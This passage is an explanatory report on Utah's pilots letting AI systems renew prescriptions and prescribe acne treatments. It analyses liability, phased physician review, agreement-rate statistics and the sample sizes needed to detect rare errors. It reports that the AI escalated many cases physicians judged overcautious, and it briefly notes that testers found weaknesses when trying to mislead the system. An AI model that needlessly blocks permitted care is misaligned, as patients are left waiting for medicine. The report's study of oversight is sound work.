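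The AMA's principle fits a staged approach, in which doctors approve every case until the results justify approving fewer, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the Doctronic pilot began. He wants AI to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

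### Who is liable when a reviewer approves an error

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the harm it causes, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Suppose an AI system recommends renewing a patient's lisinopril, and the doctor approves the renewal although the screen shows a dangerously high potassium result. If the patient then has a cardiac arrest, the system's recommendation would probably be a weak defence, because the doctor could see the result.

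The case is harder if the system misread the result and showed the doctor a normal value, because the doctor may have acted reasonably on what was on the screen. The patient could argue that the company should pay, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor. Few people have asked courts to decide this. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also describes the malpractice rules as unsettled and advises providers to consider how far they share liability with the system.

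EU law is somewhat clearer about the developer's liability. The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim against the software's developer without proving negligence, but must show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

Contracts can make it harder for an injured patient to recover compensation. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and, for prescription renewals, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the damages cap. The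 office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but insurance helps an injured patient only if the company is liable or agrees to settle.

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a provider who relies on the AI will not face state licensing discipline if they only lend their name to the prescription and have no direct contact with the patient. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so this protection would not stop a lawsuit.

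A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than allow the use of their name, so the waiver may not protect the doctor from discipline for a careless approval. If it doesn't, a doctor who never looks at a case is safer from discipline than one who looks and misses something, which would give doctors a reason to avoid reviewing. Those who did review would bear the responsibility that Toro-Tobon and colleagues fear developers will pass to doctors.

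### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so a company can test an AI product under supervision, an arrangement called a *regulatory sandbox*. Doctronic signed its agreement with the state in October 2025 and opened its service to patients in January 2026.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must escalate complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

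The published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval before action |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out | Later review |
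| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Later review of a sample |

After the first phase, the system would act without anyone authorising each case, moving it from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Utah's plan goes straight from approval beforehand to review afterwards, with no person watching the renewals live. Doctronic's software is supposed to monitor every conversation and alert a physician to dangerous ones.

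The pharmacist would then be the last person who can stop a wrong renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, and pharmacists can refer any case to a Doctronic physician. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas the AI can't. This provides a real check only if the pharmacist does it rather than assuming that Doctronic has already checked everything.

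In phase two, a clinician must review each prescription "soon after" the system issues it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement gives no deadline. A physician who reviews a prescription the same afternoon may be able to cancel it before the patient collects it, but a week later may be too late.

### Patients or prescriptions?

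Accounts differ on whether the number 250 refers to prescriptions in each drug class or to patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also counts renewals per class. The agreement specifies the first 250 patients and does not mention a separate count for each class. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also gives 250 patients.

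The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine broad classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health, so requiring 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews and would ensure that physicians saw enough cases of every kind. With 250 patients in total, a class that few people request could move to phase two after only a few reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing, so Doctronic may now follow a stricter version, but the signed text requires only 250 patients.

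Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every case in that phase until another 1,000 patients have used the system.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a minimum for that rate. State officials have said that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it must approve a company's benchmarks before anyone signs an agreement. It also says that it publishes the agreement so the public can see the standard, but without a number, the public can't tell whether Doctronic has met it.

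### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter asking for suspension. They warned that without a clinician's reassessment at each refill, people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The *JAMA Health Forum* commentary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they may find other health problems.

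The state refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This review is less reassuring than it sounds, because physicians have missed many planted errors in experiments. It also doesn't fully answer the board, because approving a chat summary is not the same as examining a patient.

The office replied in its May memo that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's standard too. Covering doctors commonly work through a queue of refill requests, giving each one limited attention. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of some medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber. These comparisons are fair, but the office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. It also concedes that up-to-date tests matter most for long-term illness, the pilot's main target.

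Lisinopril is one of the roughly 190 drugs that Doctronic may renew. According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but patients on lisinopril need tests of potassium and kidney function. The system may not have those results. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed but not blood test results, so the reviewer may have only the patient's word that a recent test was normal.

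The office considered allowing renewals only for patients who shared their medical record or had a telehealth appointment. It rejected that option partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask patients who decline both to explain why.

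The office proposed stricter conditions for some drugs. It wanted Doctronic to stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current blood tests on file and see a physician after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It proposed no such condition for lisinopril. The Inquirer reported that the state had removed several drugs from the list by July, including one for irregular heartbeats.

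### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes them. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

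For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated the case | 19 | 9 (would have renewed) |

The AI and the physician therefore agreed in about 85 of every 100 cases. The nine unnecessary escalations took up physicians' time and may have delayed patients' medicine. The six disputed renewals matter more for safety, because in the later phases the system would have sent them to the pharmacy by itself.

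Fierce Healthcare reports a more favourable figure, with at least one of two physicians finding the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had disputed, and approved about two-thirds of them. Nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved, so the second physician could overturn a rejection but had no chance to catch a mistake that the first had missed. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99%, so the 97% figure is not strong evidence that the renewals were right.

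The 91% figure does show that the AI's recommendations looked reasonable to most physicians who saw them. A badly faulty system would probably have done worse. The figure also shows that the reviewers didn't approve everything automatically.

The agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the renewals were safe. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they were judging a recommendation already in front of them, so automation bias could have raised the rate. They also relied on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new medicine, the physician might not have known to ask about it. Nobody has reported what happened to the patients' health afterwards.

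Independent physicians with access to the full medical record could provide a better test by deciding each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state's office has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. The office could also have Doctronic plant unsafe requests in the queue to measure how many the reviewers stop.

Other safety information from the pilot is limited but mildly encouraging. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where its physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have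 robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

### How many cases would rule out a rare serious error

Suppose the state wanted to be 95% confident that the AI makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals. As in the calculation for the AMIE clinic study, the chance of finding no serious error in *n* independent cases, here 0.999^*n*, has to fall to 5%:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000*

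Physicians would therefore have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error. If they found one, they would have to review about 4,700 in total, and if they found two, about 6,300.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error found | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

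If each patient renewed one drug, 250 reviews could find no serious errors even if the true rate were 12 per 1,000 renewals. Completing phase two would bring the total to 1,250 patients, who would need to average 2.4 renewals each to reach 3,000. Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third prescription. But renewals for the same person are not independent tests, because one misunderstanding about that person could affect all of them.

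The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a third, as in Biro's study, they would need about 9,000 reviews with no serious error found, instead of 3,000. A total across all drugs can also hide a problem with one of them. If 3,000 renewals were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have only about 16, far too few to rule out a serious error in 1 in 20 lisinopril renewals.

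Changes to the software make reviews of earlier cases less informative. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals because physicians had found some escalations overcautious. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic loosens the system, the additional renewals it approves will be ones the old version would have escalated, and the earlier reviews provide little evidence about those.

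The monthly samples in phase three would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in 1 in 1,000, it would make ten serious errors a month. Even with perfect reviewers, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Sampling works better for common errors, so to catch rare ones the state would also need reports from patients and pharmacists, and closer review of the riskiest drugs.

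Utah could relax approval for some drugs before it has seen 3,000 perfect cases. An unnecessary renewal of an allergy tablet does far less harm than an unsafe renewal of a blood thinner, so the state could move allergy tablets to later review after a few hundred cases and keep approval for blood thinners until it had thousands. A single threshold of 250 patients for every drug doesn't account for this difference in harm.

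### The acne pilot and the latest status

Tanner's report shows that the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase in November. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the pilot has apparently continued beyond its first term. It is unclear whether the pilot has stayed in phase one because fewer than 250 patients have used it or because the state wants more evidence.

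Utah has also allowed AI to issue first prescriptions, not only renewals, in a one-year pilot that another company, Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne, who upload photographs of their face and answer health questions. The system then chooses from a set of treatments approved in advance, and it can prescribe only topical medicines.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system will prescribe by itself and a physician will review the cases daily. After that, physicians will review a sample each week. Daily review is a clearer commitment than "soon after", and it gives the physician a better chance of correcting a mistake before the patient has used much of the cream.

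A first prescription requires more judgment than a renewal, because no doctor has previously decided that the drug suits the patient. Starting with acne creams is sensible, since they are much less likely than blood thinners to cause serious harm. But the samples are even smaller than Doctronic's. If all 600 patients in the first two stages received one prescription each and physicians found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 200.

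Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Both figures come from the company, and agreement has the same limits here as in the Doctronic pilot. This time, members of the medical licensing board helped develop the pilot, according to the head of the state's AI office.

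Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises questions Utah can't settle. The software may be a medical device that needed FDA's permission before the pilot started, and federal law may allow only licensed humans to prescribe. Utah has also approved a system from August AI that would authorise routine refills and one from Expect Fitness that would design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by early October.
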